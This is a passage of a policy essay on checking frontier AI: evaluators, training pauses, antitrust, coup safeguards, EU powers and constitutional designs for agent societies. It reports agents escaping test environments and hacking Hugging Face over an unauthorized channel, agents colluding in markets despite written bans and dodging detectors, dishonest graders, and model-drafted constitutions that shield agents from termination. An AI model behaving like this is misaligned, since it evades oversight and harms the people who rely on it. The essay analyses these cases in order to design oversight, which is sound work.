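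Amodei's plan has three parts. Developers would accept embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance. He does not want to halt training. He argues that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study, but that today's models do show them, so researchers could make good use of an extra year or two.

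In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would put much of this into effect. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators in. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A working check needs comparable capability, independence, information, a motive and the means to act in time, and each measure supplies some of these five conditions.

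| Proposal | Conditions it supplies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory risk assessments | Information | The developer assesses itself |
| Outside testing and audits | Information, and independence if someone else picks the auditor | The auditor can't stop a release |
| Embedded evaluators | Fuller and earlier information | They depend on the developer for access |
| Government power to block training | Comparable capability and the means to act | Officials may lack information or misuse the power |
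| A wait of 60 to 90 days | Time to act | Someone has to verify that the company is waiting |

None of these proposals gives the overseers a motive to act. Evaluators have their reputations to protect, but a government that expects AI to bring growth or military strength may prefer not to use its power to block.

A 90-day wait would matter most if AI research became very fast. If a company needs a year to develop each new generation of AI, the wait stretches the cycle to 15 months and lowers the pace by a fifth. If automation shortens the work to one month, the wait stretches the cycle to four months, so a company that could have built twelve generations in a year builds three. With the wait, no company could build more than about four generations a year, however fast its agents worked.

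These figures assume that work on the next generation stops during the wait. In practice the company's employees and its older models would keep working on it, so the slowdown would be smaller. A company could also try to avoid the rule by improving its model in many small steps, none of which made it "much stronger". To prevent this, a regulator would have to compare each model with the last one that completed a wait, rather than with the previous version.

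Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call in September. The November plan met more resistance. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Trump has opposed federal AI legislation. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house.

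### What embedded evaluators have done so far

Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-like access without waiting for a law to require it, as the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026). It explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can study that information and publish their conclusions.

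EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have desks and company equipment, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. METR can publish its findings without the company's approval, a point Boero (2026) also highlights in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But Anthropic can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them. A company with that power can remove the evidence readers need to judge an evaluator's verdict, even though it can't change the verdict itself.

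METR's work has shown both the value and the limits of such access. Its October estimate of Anthropic's acceleration depended on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. At OpenAI, METR's investigators arrived only after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Nobody has yet published a case in which an embedded evaluator found a danger during training and the company changed its plans because of it.

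Funding is another difficulty. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Accenture earns much of its income by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with leading developers. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

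In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the arrangement can work without the force of law. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the supervisors regulators station inside large banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit those supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Anthropic invited its evaluators and could presumably ask them to leave. Karpf also asks what the evaluators earn. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects an evaluator who does similar work for a fifth of that to apply for a job there eventually. If evaluators earn as much as employees do, Karpf suspects the money would come from investors in Anthropic. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

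These are strong objections to a voluntary scheme, but legal backing isn't enough on its own either. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervisors with legal authority inside the largest banks. A review it commissioned in 2009 from David Beim, a finance professor, found them too deferential to the banks. People who spend every day in a company's offices tend to adopt its point of view, whoever pays them. It would help to rotate evaluators between companies, bar them from working for a developer for a few years afterward, and pay them from a common fund that every developer has to support.

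Expertise is harder to arrange. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, argued in October that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare. She added that evaluators may miss what a model can do as an agent if they test it without its surrounding software, which can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need developers' employees to be willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, ten days after the accord, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

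The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he answered that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026).

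The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, and both sides could be partly right, since somebody can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. A company that holds dangerous technical secrets has to control who receives them. But whoever is right, an engineer who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs may decide to answer an evaluator's questions as briefly as possible.

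California's law on frontier AI protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but mainly when they report to state or federal authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act. Private evaluators aren't among the recipients it names. Lawmakers could add accredited evaluators, or companies could write down in advance what employees may tell evaluators. If a rule like that had existed at OpenAI, the two sides could at least have argued about its wording.

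### Slowing down together without forming a cartel

The leading developers are so closely matched that one that waited 90 days alone would probably be overtaken by a competitor that might be less careful. If they all waited, none would fall behind, so each has a reason to seek an agreement.

But antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to compete less, and an agreement to delay better products looks a lot like a cartel. Good intentions are not a defense. Engineers in the United States once had a code of ethics that forbade them to bid against each other on price, on the grounds that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

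Companies can also use an agreement about safety to avoid improving it. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of using a joint program on pollution controls to delay those controls. It alleged that they shared patents and agreed on when to introduce new devices, which ensured that no carmaker would put pressure on the others by being first. The companies settled without admitting guilt. AI developers that agreed on the pace of safety work could end up delaying it in the same way, which would stop the race to the top that Amodei hopes for.

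Amodei accepts that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" and will need government support. The companies haven't all asked for the same thing. OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust exemption when it discussed safety with its competitors in September. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and favor setting up safety talks under a structure of their own until Washington provides real leadership. Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he writes, but notes that each of his proposals benefits Anthropic. The company already does the testing he wants the government to require of everyone else, and it could revise its position whenever the rules got in its way.

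The cost of outside scrutiny would weigh most on smaller companies. If the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest in evaluation is any guide, thorough scrutiny of a leading developer costs around $200 million a year, more than many start-ups ever raise. Desai warns that assessments too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market, and wants the requirements to match the risk. A rule could apply only to models above a certain level of capability or computing power. Small companies would then be exempt until they became serious competitors, when their investors would have to pay for both chips and compliance.

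A law requiring every developer to wait would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything. They are free to lobby for such a law together. An antitrust exemption is therefore mainly useful if Congress doesn't pass that law. This gives some support to Hanley and Rao's suspicion, although companies that expect Congress to do nothing could ask for an exemption in good faith.

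Without a new law, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. The department revived this procedure in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026). The answer covers only the companies that asked and the conduct they described, and the department can change its mind. In August it withdrew its 1987 letter to a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote. Such a letter could cover a joint test for dangerous capabilities, but it would be an unreliable basis for an agreement to give up months of progress, especially as customers and competitors could still sue.

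The Defense Production Act of 1950 goes further by letting officials sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for the national defense and giving participants a defense against antitrust claims. The attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose, government representatives must attend the meetings, and the agreement expires after a fixed period unless officials renew it. The government used the law in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate on scarce equipment during the pandemic. Lawyers would argue over whether slowing AI counts as national defense, but these conditions are a good model for keeping talks about safety separate from talks about the market. For example, a pacing agreement could cover tests, thresholds and waiting periods, and forbid any discussion of prices, customers, salaries or product plans.

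Verifying that developers are keeping to an agreed pace could help them collude. Cartels often fall apart because members cheat and the others can't tell, and evaluators who confirmed that every developer was complying would provide the monitoring a cartel needs. If detailed findings go to a regulator, and competitors learn only whether each company has complied, a pacing agreement can hold without helping the companies coordinate anything else. This would also keep a company from learning how close its competitors are. In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, that knowledge can make a company less careful.

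### Rules aimed at the misuse of power

The accord and most of Amodei's proposals address models that do something their developers didn't want. A model that does what a power-hungry executive or president wants could pass all of those tests. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson and colleagues, recommends measures against that danger.

Developers would train their models to refuse to help with a coup and put the same restriction into their contracts with governments. Governments would adopt rules barring official AI systems from serving a party's interests and barring any one person from commanding enough military AI to overthrow the government.

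People who seize power usually claim to be defending the constitution. In a disputed election, both candidates might order the army's AI to protect the legitimate government, and a general rule against coups doesn't settle which order the system should obey. More specific rules would work better. For instance, a system could refuse to act against a legislature or a court without authorization from several named officials in different branches. Such rules have to exist before the crisis, when nobody knows which side they will favor.

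Rules do little good if somebody can secretly train a model to ignore them, so Davidson and colleagues also want audits for secret loyalties and strong protection against tampering. Evaluators with access to the training process would be most useful here, because they could check who changed the training data as well as how the finished model answers questions.

They also want developers to share access to their best systems with several independent groups. This measure does more than any other discussed here to make capabilities comparable. If a president's staff had AI that could draft a thousand legal arguments overnight, and the legislators and judges reviewing them had last year's model, the review would be a formality. Sharing the best systems makes it more likely that someone will steal or misuse them. A developer could limit that risk by giving auditors, courts and legislators access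 on secure computers and leaving out the abilities that are most dangerous and least useful for oversight, such as help with designing pathogens.

Finally, governments would buy military AI from several providers. Suppose each provider's systems have a 5 percent chance of containing a secret loyalty, independently of the others. If an army relies on one provider, there is a 5 percent chance that all its AI is compromised. If it divides its systems equally among three, the chance that at least one provider's systems are compromised rises to 14 percent, but the chance that two or more providers' systems are compromised is only 0.7 percent. Using several providers therefore makes a successful coup less likely, as long as the loyal systems can resist the disloyal ones.

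The 5 percent figure is invented, and the assumption of independence is optimistic, since one developer's models may learn from another's answers. Buying from several providers protects the public from a disloyal supplier, but it also leaves the public more exposed to a government that wants an obedient one. The government can more easily get around a developer that refuses a request, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic sought limits on military uses of Claude.

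### Europe's powers

The European Union has gone further than the United States in making its rules enforceable. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). The fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

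These powers supply what the accord lacks. The Commission can demand information and act on what it learns, and it doesn't depend on the developers for funding. However, the fines may be too small to change the behavior of a company in a race. The maximum fine, 3 percent of annual turnover, is about eleven days' revenue. If a rule delayed a new model by 90 days, the extra revenue from breaking the rule would exceed that fine if the model raised the company's revenue by more than about 12 percent over that time. Losing access to the European market would hurt the company far more, but European customers would also lose its products and might blame the Commission.

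The first serious test may come soon. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December. Agents from both companies had escaped test environments and broken into other systems. By October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover such testing because it exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, European law is weakest for models that a company never sells but uses to build other models, which is where automated research creates the most danger.

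### Who checks the government?

Every enforceable rule gives power to whoever enforces it. A government that can block training at any company can block it at a company whose owner has criticized the president and let a friendlier company go ahead. Davidson and colleagues treat heads of state as possible coup leaders, along with executives and generals. Judges may defer to the government when it invokes national security, as the appeals court did when it upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

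The danger depends on what kind of power the government has. If officials can only refuse permission, they can delay a developer but can't make it build an AI that serves them. The power to direct training or take over the models is much closer to what someone planning a coup would need. Amodei's blocking power is the more limited kind. Even so, a government that refuses often enough decides which companies survive, and those companies will want to please it.

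The rules could divide authority among separate institutions, as constitutions have long done. A legislature could set the same thresholds for dangerous training for every company. An agency with its own technical staff could measure whether a model crosses them, and a court could decide whether a block on training should continue. An official who suspected an immediate danger could stop a training run for, say, two weeks, after which the block would end unless a judge renewed it. That would give the agency enough time to examine the model without ruining the company. The judge would need independent experts, because otherwise the only people in the courtroom who understood the model would work for the company or for the agency that wanted to stop the training.

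The Commission combines more of these tasks, since it both investigates companies and decides on fines. But companies can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or raise a fine. No single national leader controls the Commission, either, which makes it harder for one politician to use its powers against their enemies.

In the United States, Davidson and colleagues want Congress as well as the executive to have enough technical expertise to oversee AI projects. That would be a large change. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier House report on AI policy "obsolete". If Congress can't keep its understanding of AI current, it will have to rely on what the companies or the president tell it, and neither is a good source on its own misuse of power.

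## Could AI agents be governed by a constitution?

Constitutions usually divide power among people, but a separation of powers might also work for AI agents. Researchers have begun to design such systems and test parts of them.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call the general approach *institutional alignment*. Developers now shape a model's behavior largely by having people rate its answers and training it on the ratings. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child and doubt it can work for billions of agents. Human societies rely on shared roles, so they don't need everyone to be virtuous. A courtroom, for example, works because people know what a judge, an attorney and a jury are supposed to do, whoever fills those roles. Agents would need similar roles, and which agent filled a role would matter less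 than whether it could perform it.

Governments would have their own AI systems, built around values such as transparency and due process. A labor department's AI might examine a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might judge whether an executive agency's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Private companies' systems would check the government's in return. Evans and colleagues think that without such systems, a financial regulator's staff would be using spreadsheets to look for collusion among AI-assisted trading platforms.

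Roles seem to matter, since the coding teams that Srinivasan and colleagues tested did much better with a safety lead. But an agent may not perform its role honestly, as the lenient graders in Potter and colleagues' tests showed.

### Ostrom's principles

Evans and colleagues cite *Governing the Commons* (1990), by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, for the idea of institutional alignment. Ostrom studied communities that manage fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. These are common-pool resources, which *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines as resources that are costly to keep people away from, and of which each person's use leaves less for others. The communities that had managed them successfully for a long time tended to share eight features:

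1. Everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions.
3. The people who live under the rules help to make them.
4. Somebody monitors the resource and its users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness of the offense.
6. Users have an accessible way to settle disputes.
7. Outside authorities respect the community's right to govern itself.
8. In larger systems, local institutions operate within regional or national ones.

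Ostrom and other researchers also tested self-government in laboratory games. According to Ruan and Zhang, whose design for agents appears below, groups that couldn't communicate achieved 37 percent of the best possible result, while groups that talked repeatedly and chose their own penalties achieved 97 to 100 percent.

Evans and colleagues adopt the general lesson that lasting institutions can do what individual virtue can't, but they leave out most of the detail, including who would appoint the auditing AIs, what they could inspect, and what would happen if a company ignored their findings.

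Agents also differ from the villagers Ostrom studied. People in a fishing community know who its members are, while an agent's owner can start a hundred copies in a minute. *Governance by Design* (2026) adds that Ostrom's principles assume a community with stable shared values. Agents from different developers may not share any values, so their institutions would also have to create them and monitor whether they last.

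Some of Ostrom's findings seem to carry over to AI agents. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes groups of four agents that shared a resource, with one agent dominant. When the dominant agent ran GPT-5 and could take whatever remained, it exhausted the resource within two to four rounds. With a limit of $30 a round, the resource lasted all 12 rounds. However, the researchers imposed that limit, and a real constitution would need a way to impose one on an unwilling agent.

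### One rule's path through AgentCity

Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose a far more detailed design in *AgentCity*. They work for the NetX Foundation, which is developing a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep jointly so that nobody can quietly alter it. They worry that agents with different owners will plan, execute and evaluate work together without any person being able to follow what they do. In their design, agents make the working rules, software executes them, and people judge the results. The rules are *smart contracts*, programs on the blockchain that run automatically when certain conditions hold.

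Suppose 200 agents share a pool of money and computing time, and one of them proposes a rule for spending part of it on a database. The agents would build the database in three steps, each with a budget, a deadline and a minimum quality standard. The proposal needs five sponsors. A clerk agent then publishes data on past performance, and the agents take a straw poll and debate for up to three rounds.

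At least 120 of the 200 agents must vote, and each ranks all the competing proposals. The winner is the proposal that beats the most others in head-to-head comparisons. Software checks that the winning proposal stays within the budget, requires skills that some agent has, keeps the branches separate and puts the steps in a workable order. Another clerk agent enters the details into a standard contract, and a program compares every entry with the approved proposal before the contract takes effect.

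Agents then bid for the work, and the contract weighs their quality and price. The winning agent must submit a digital fingerprint of its activity log before anyone evaluates its work, so that it can't rewrite the log later. Monitoring software freezes the agent if it departs too far from its usual behavior. Other software checks the result, and for valuable tasks several agents repeat the work. If the work passes, the agent becomes entitled to payment.

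A panel of at least five people handles disputed results and frozen agents. It can lift a freeze, order a penalty or amend the constitution, but it can't write the agents' working rules or carry out their tasks. Nobody on the panel may own an agent involved in the case, and a two-thirds majority can take away a member's deposit for misconduct.

Every agent has a registered human owner, and anything the agent creates has the same owner. If an agent starts a second agent that supplies a faulty tool, the record leads back to one person, who can lose a deposit. The record doesn't show whether that person intended or understood what the agent did. Ruan and Zhang concede that an owner who is willing to lose the money can continue the abuse until someone detects it.

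Ruan and Zhang planned to compare four versions of the system. The baseline has no rules, the second version gives agents only written instructions, the third enforces contracts in software, and the full version adds financial incentives and human judgment. Each version would run ten times with 200 agents for 200 rounds. A second experiment would compare the baseline with the full version using six different numbers of agents, from 50 to 1,000. They predicted that agents would complete more than 80 percent of their projects under the full system and less than 40 percent without rules.

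Their April 2026 paper reports no results from either experiment. They had run only pilot studies with five agents and imitation contracts, which showed that the experiment was feasible. In September, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) still listed AgentCity as having no completed evaluation. Even a successful experiment wouldn't test the human branch, because a program with fixed rules would play the judges. It also couldn't separate the effects of incentives and judges, because the full version adds both at once.

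A companion paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), would make the agents legally identifiable businesses that run inside secure hardware. AgentCity's public record shows which programs were connected but not what happened inside them, a gap the hardware could help with. Serious disputes would go to a body whose members make decisions through the blockchain. Ruan extends the scheme from single companies to joint ventures, supply chains and finally a global economy, using a hypothetical example of settling payments across borders. The economy would use the NetX token, so the foundation has a financial interest in the design. Ruan leaves open what would make everyone bound by the system accept its decisions as legitimate.

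### Enforced rules and written bans

The best evidence that rules can restrain agents comes from a simpler experiment. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets in which two companies sold the same two products. In each round, agents running the companies decided how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but they could collude by each taking over one product.

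The researchers tested three models in six pairings, three of the same model and three mixed. They ran 90 simulations without rules, 90 in which the agents' instructions forbade collusion, and 90 with published rules that software enforced. A detection program checked the companies' output for suspicious patterns. Companies received a warning for a first offense and fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit for later ones, and persistent offenders could be suspended from the market. Companies could also regain their good standing.

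Punishment should deter a company that cares only about profit if

*p* × *S* ≥ *G*,

where *G* is the extra profit per round from colluding, *p* is the chance that colluding triggers a penalty, and *S* is the expected cost of that penalty. If collusion earns an extra $100 and the chance of a penalty is 25 percent, the penalty has to cost at least $400. A written ban changes neither *p* nor *S*.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues rated collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). The rating depended on how much each company specialized in one product and how much one company dominated each product, compared with a competitive market.

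| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71% of runs | 69% | 24% |
| Severe collusion | 50% of runs | 44% | 6% |

Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written ban had little effect overall. With two GPT-5 Mini agents, the average rating rose from 2.9 to 3.6 under the ban. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, which is more evidence that buying agents from different developers doesn't prevent collusion.

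The agents often broke the enforced rules, even though they could read them. The software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, or about eight penalties per run. The detection program looked for specialization and dominance, the same patterns the researchers used to rate collusion, so the ratings could have missed agents that learned to avoid those patterns and kept prices high another way. Total profits fell by 16 percent, but fines may account for part of the drop. In a market with only two companies, suspending one also gives the other a temporary monopoly.

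### When agents write the laws

The researchers wrote the rules in those markets, whereas AgentCity's agents would make many of their own. Rehm tested a similar arrangement with groups of five agents that shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds. The agents proposed laws as short computer programs, saw a preview of each law's effects, and voted. Approved laws took effect automatically.

When there were plenty of fish, the share of groups that finished without anyone starving rose from 52.5 percent without laws to 75 percent with them. That difference is no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrects for the number of comparisons. When the lake couldn't feed all five agents, laws raised the share only from zero to 2.5 percent. Agents often proposed removing a member so that the others could survive, but they nearly always voted the proposal down. A shared reserve of food raised the share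 to 27.5 percent, and in almost all of those groups nobody had to leave.

Votes also depended on how the ballot presented a law. Agents approved one removal law 8 percent of the time when the preview named the agent who would be removed, and 55 percent of the time when the removal would happen later and the preview named nobody. When Rehm replaced the summary of the law with its complete code, approval fell to 4 percent and 35 percent respectively, but the gap remained. Most voters described the removal in their own words, so they had understood it.

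AgentCity publishes laws as readable code, which is supposed to make agents accountable, but whoever prepares the ballot can still influence the vote. Clerk agents supplied by the system present the evidence and run the debate. The clerks can't vote, but Ruan and Zhang assume they are trustworthy and don't analyze what would happen if they weren't.

Agents may also be reluctant to punish one another. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that agents made by debate with rules that an automated search had found in advance. In one game, each agent chose how many of its 10 tokens to put into a pool, which grew by half before the agents shared it equally. The search produced a rule to contribute everything and pay to punish anyone who didn't. That rule scored 0.47 on a scale of social stability with a practical maximum of about 0.6, compared with 0.38 for the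 agents' own rules. In 30 runs across three kinds of game, debating agents never proposed punishment.

But the imposed rules couldn't adapt when the researchers changed the game so that the pool shrank by a quarter. Agents under those rules still had to contribute and scored 0.48, while agents that made their own rules scored 0.54 and agents with no rules scored 0.51. Niranjani and colleagues suggest starting with imposed rules and letting agents amend them. AgentCity partly follows this pattern, since people write the procedures and agents write the contracts.

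### A constitution for a building

A constitution may be easier to enforce in a small physical space. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) sets out a research agenda for buildings where agents represent tenants, operators and the electricity grid. A program called a verifier would have to approve every command from an agent before it reached the building's equipment.

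Ghoroghi illustrates this with a hypothetical office building on a summer afternoon. Ordinary rules keep the temperature between 21 and 26°C, though the tenants' agent may accept 27°C in return for payment. A constitutional rule forbids temperatures above 28°C in any occupied room, even if the agents agree to them.

At 13:20 the grid's agent offers to pay for a cut of 120 kilowatts between 14:00 and 16:00, and needs an answer within a minute. The operator's agent proposes a cut of 150 kilowatts, because a larger one pays more. The verifier predicts that the top floor would reach 27.5°C, give or take 1.2 degrees. Because the temperature could reach 28.7°C, the verifier rejects the plan and returns its reasons four seconds after receiving it. The building stays on its normal schedule.

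The operator's agent then offers to cool the building in advance and cut only 120 kilowatts. The predicted peak is now 26.7°C, or 27.9°C at worst, and the verifier approves the plan 47 seconds after the original request. Ghoroghi notes that margins of error in practice are often larger than the 1.2 degrees used here. With a margin of 1.5 degrees, the verifier would have refused the second plan too, so whoever sets the margin has power over the building.

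An operator that thinks a refusal was wrong can appeal to an independent audit body, where people decide. These appeals would be hard to judge because nobody can measure what would have happened if the plan had gone ahead, whereas thermometers will show when the verifier has wrongly allowed a plan. Auditors would have to replay the refused plan in a more detailed simulation, using the actual weather. Ghoroghi wants compensation for both kinds of mistake but does not say who would pay.

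### How the designs meet the five conditions

| Condition | AgentCity | Simulated markets | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable capability | Software can freeze any registered agent | Software can fine or suspend either company | The verifier controls access to the equipment |
| Independence | The founders supply the clerk agents | The detection program uses no language model | The verifier is separate from the agents, but its funding is undecided |
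| Information | Contracts are public, but agents' reasoning is hidden | The program sees output, not intentions | Sensors can fail, or someone can tamper with them |
| Motive | Owners and judges can lose deposits | Penalties are automatic | Refusals are automatic |
| Means to act in time | Freezes are fast, but human judgment is slow | Penalties follow the offense | Refusals come before any harm |

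The designs' greatest advantage over human institutions is that a program can block a forbidden command without needing a motive, whereas Madison needed ambitious officials who would defend their offices. But people still have to maintain the program, pay for it and resist pressure to switch it off, and the designs give them little motive to do so, apart from the deposits of AgentCity's judges.

### Who writes and amends the constitution?

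In AgentCity, the people who finance the system define its purpose and write its basic rules, and only people can change them. Agents decide what work gets done, but not the voting procedures or the standards others use to judge them. Ruan and Zhang accept that this limits their claim of self-government. The arrangement also leaves out people who neither finance the system nor own an agent, even if its work affects them.

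Each agent has one vote, so an owner who can afford deposits for more agents gets more votes. If 120 agents take part, an owner of 61 can decide the outcome. To prevent this, Ruan and Zhang rely on deposits and on software that looks for coordinated voting, but they concede that a malicious majority of owners could capture the legislature.

Letting agents write the constitution would raise other problems. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, had models from six families draft 40 constitutions for a hypothetical community of AI agents. Every draft prohibited "digital slavery", and protection from arbitrary termination was among the most common provisions. The drafts included provisions about people only when the instructions mentioned people. Because the community was hypothetical, this doesn't prove that the models would demand such rights in practice. But a constitution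 that protected agents from termination could easily conflict with a human panel's power to freeze them.

The choice of model also affected the drafts. Half of the clauses written by one model family concerned freedom of thought and expression, compared with only 12 percent for another. A company that supplied the drafting agents could therefore shape a constitution without telling them what to write.

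Ghoroghi offers a more useful test for which rules should be hard to change. A rule belongs in the constitution if, at worst, letting the parties present change it could do more harm than keeping it fixed. The 28°C limit qualifies because the office workers who would suffer from the heat are not part of the negotiation. Changing it would require notice, the consent of every class of party, and human approval. Ghoroghi recognizes that the number is a political choice and that tenants may have agents they didn't choose.

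### Are branches that run one model really separate?

AgentCity's software can stop a legislating agent from doing a judge's job, but it can't make agents think differently from each other. If the voters, clerks and monitors all run on the same model, they may share a blind spot or a secret loyalty. Ricaud and Galushko used a single model for all the characters in each of their assemblies, and found that characters sometimes lost their distinct views or became too agreeable.

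Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that repeating a task is a poor check when the same model does it each time, and they recommend using models from several providers. This will help less than they hope if models from different companies make similar mistakes, as Kohli and others found.

Similar models would also make coordinated voting harder to detect, because the detection software flags agents whose rankings are too much alike. Five proposals can be ranked in 120 ways. If 200 agents ranked them at random, about three of those rankings would each appear on at least five ballots. Honest agents running the same model would agree far more often. The system delays a proposal only when a suspected bloc has enough votes to affect the outcome, but the agents running a popular model could easily have that many. The software would miss real conspiracies if its threshold were lenient and flag honest agents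 as conspirators if it were strict.

Branches are more clearly separate when they are different kinds of things. A simple detection program and a human judge each have their own blind spots, but they don't share a language model's. The designs are strongest where they rely on such differences.

### Can human judges keep up?

If 1,000 agents each complete ten tasks a day and one task in a hundred leads to a dispute, a panel would have 100 cases a day. At 15 minutes each, the cases would take 25 hours, and every member would have to hear all of them. Several panels could share the work, but the number of agents can grow much faster than the number of qualified judges.

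In AgentCity, a panel of human judges reviews only freezes and disputed results. If the panel is slow, the software can still freeze suspicious agents, and agents that do poor work gradually lose assignments. This limits the damage from a bad agent, but a good agent frozen by mistake must wait for the panel, and its owner loses money. Overworked judges might also approve whatever the software recommends. Ruan and Zhang accept that their system has no defense if the judges fail and most agents are hostile.

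In Ghoroghi's building, a wrongful refusal usually costs money, which the operator can recover later, so human judges don't have to work as fast as the agents. Discomfort from overheating can't be undone, so the verifier protects office workers from it in advance. The same approach could work elsewhere if software only blocked or delayed actions and people made the decisions that are hard to reverse. It would not suit emergencies in which delay causes the harm.

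### Agents that stay outside

Ghoroghi observes that penalties work only if agents value something the institution controls. An agent that never joins AgentCity has no deposit to lose there, and Ruan and Zhang rely on the blockchain's security to deal with attacks by unregistered outsiders. They start from the premise that nobody can impose rules on every agent on the open internet. AgentCity doesn't change that, but it gives agents a reason to join by letting members compete for paid work. Owners have reason to stay away if they can earn more elsewhere or if their plans would be rejected on inspection.

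Registered agents can also act outside the system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated through a channel that OpenAI hadn't authorized, and members of AgentCity could do the same without leaving a trace in its public record.

The building's verifier can stop an outsider because every command to the equipment has to pass through it. But someone could still feed the verifier false temperatures, or bypass it by sending commands directly to an air conditioner, since many building systems barely check where a signal comes from. Ghoroghi therefore wants authenticated sensors and a secure gateway to the equipment. The open internet has no such gateway, though banks, cloud companies and electricity networks each control something that many agents need.

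## Could markets, identity and liability keep agents in check?

Agents that haven't joined a constitution still need money, computing power and others to do business with. Whoever controls access to these can set conditions, so a market might restrain agents that are outside any assembly's authority. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed markets designed for this purpose. For such a market to work, people must be able to trace an agent to somebody responsible for it, and the law must establish what agents owe and whether they can own anything.

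### Designed and accidental economies

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, classify economies of AI agents in two ways. An economy is intentional if somebody designed it, and emergent if it grew as people adopted agents. It is permeable if money and shocks pass easily between it and the human economy, and impermeable if they don't. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, without a change of course, the agent economy will be emergent and highly permeable, with agents taking part in ordinary business.

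A permeable economy is dangerous because trouble spreads. In the "flash crash" of 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and automated trading played a large part. Agents that negotiate over hotel rooms, electricity and many other things could cause similar crashes in many more markets. One possible barrier is a separate currency for agents, with limits on exchanging it for dollars. But no company can create this separation alone, because its competitors' agents would go on trading freely.

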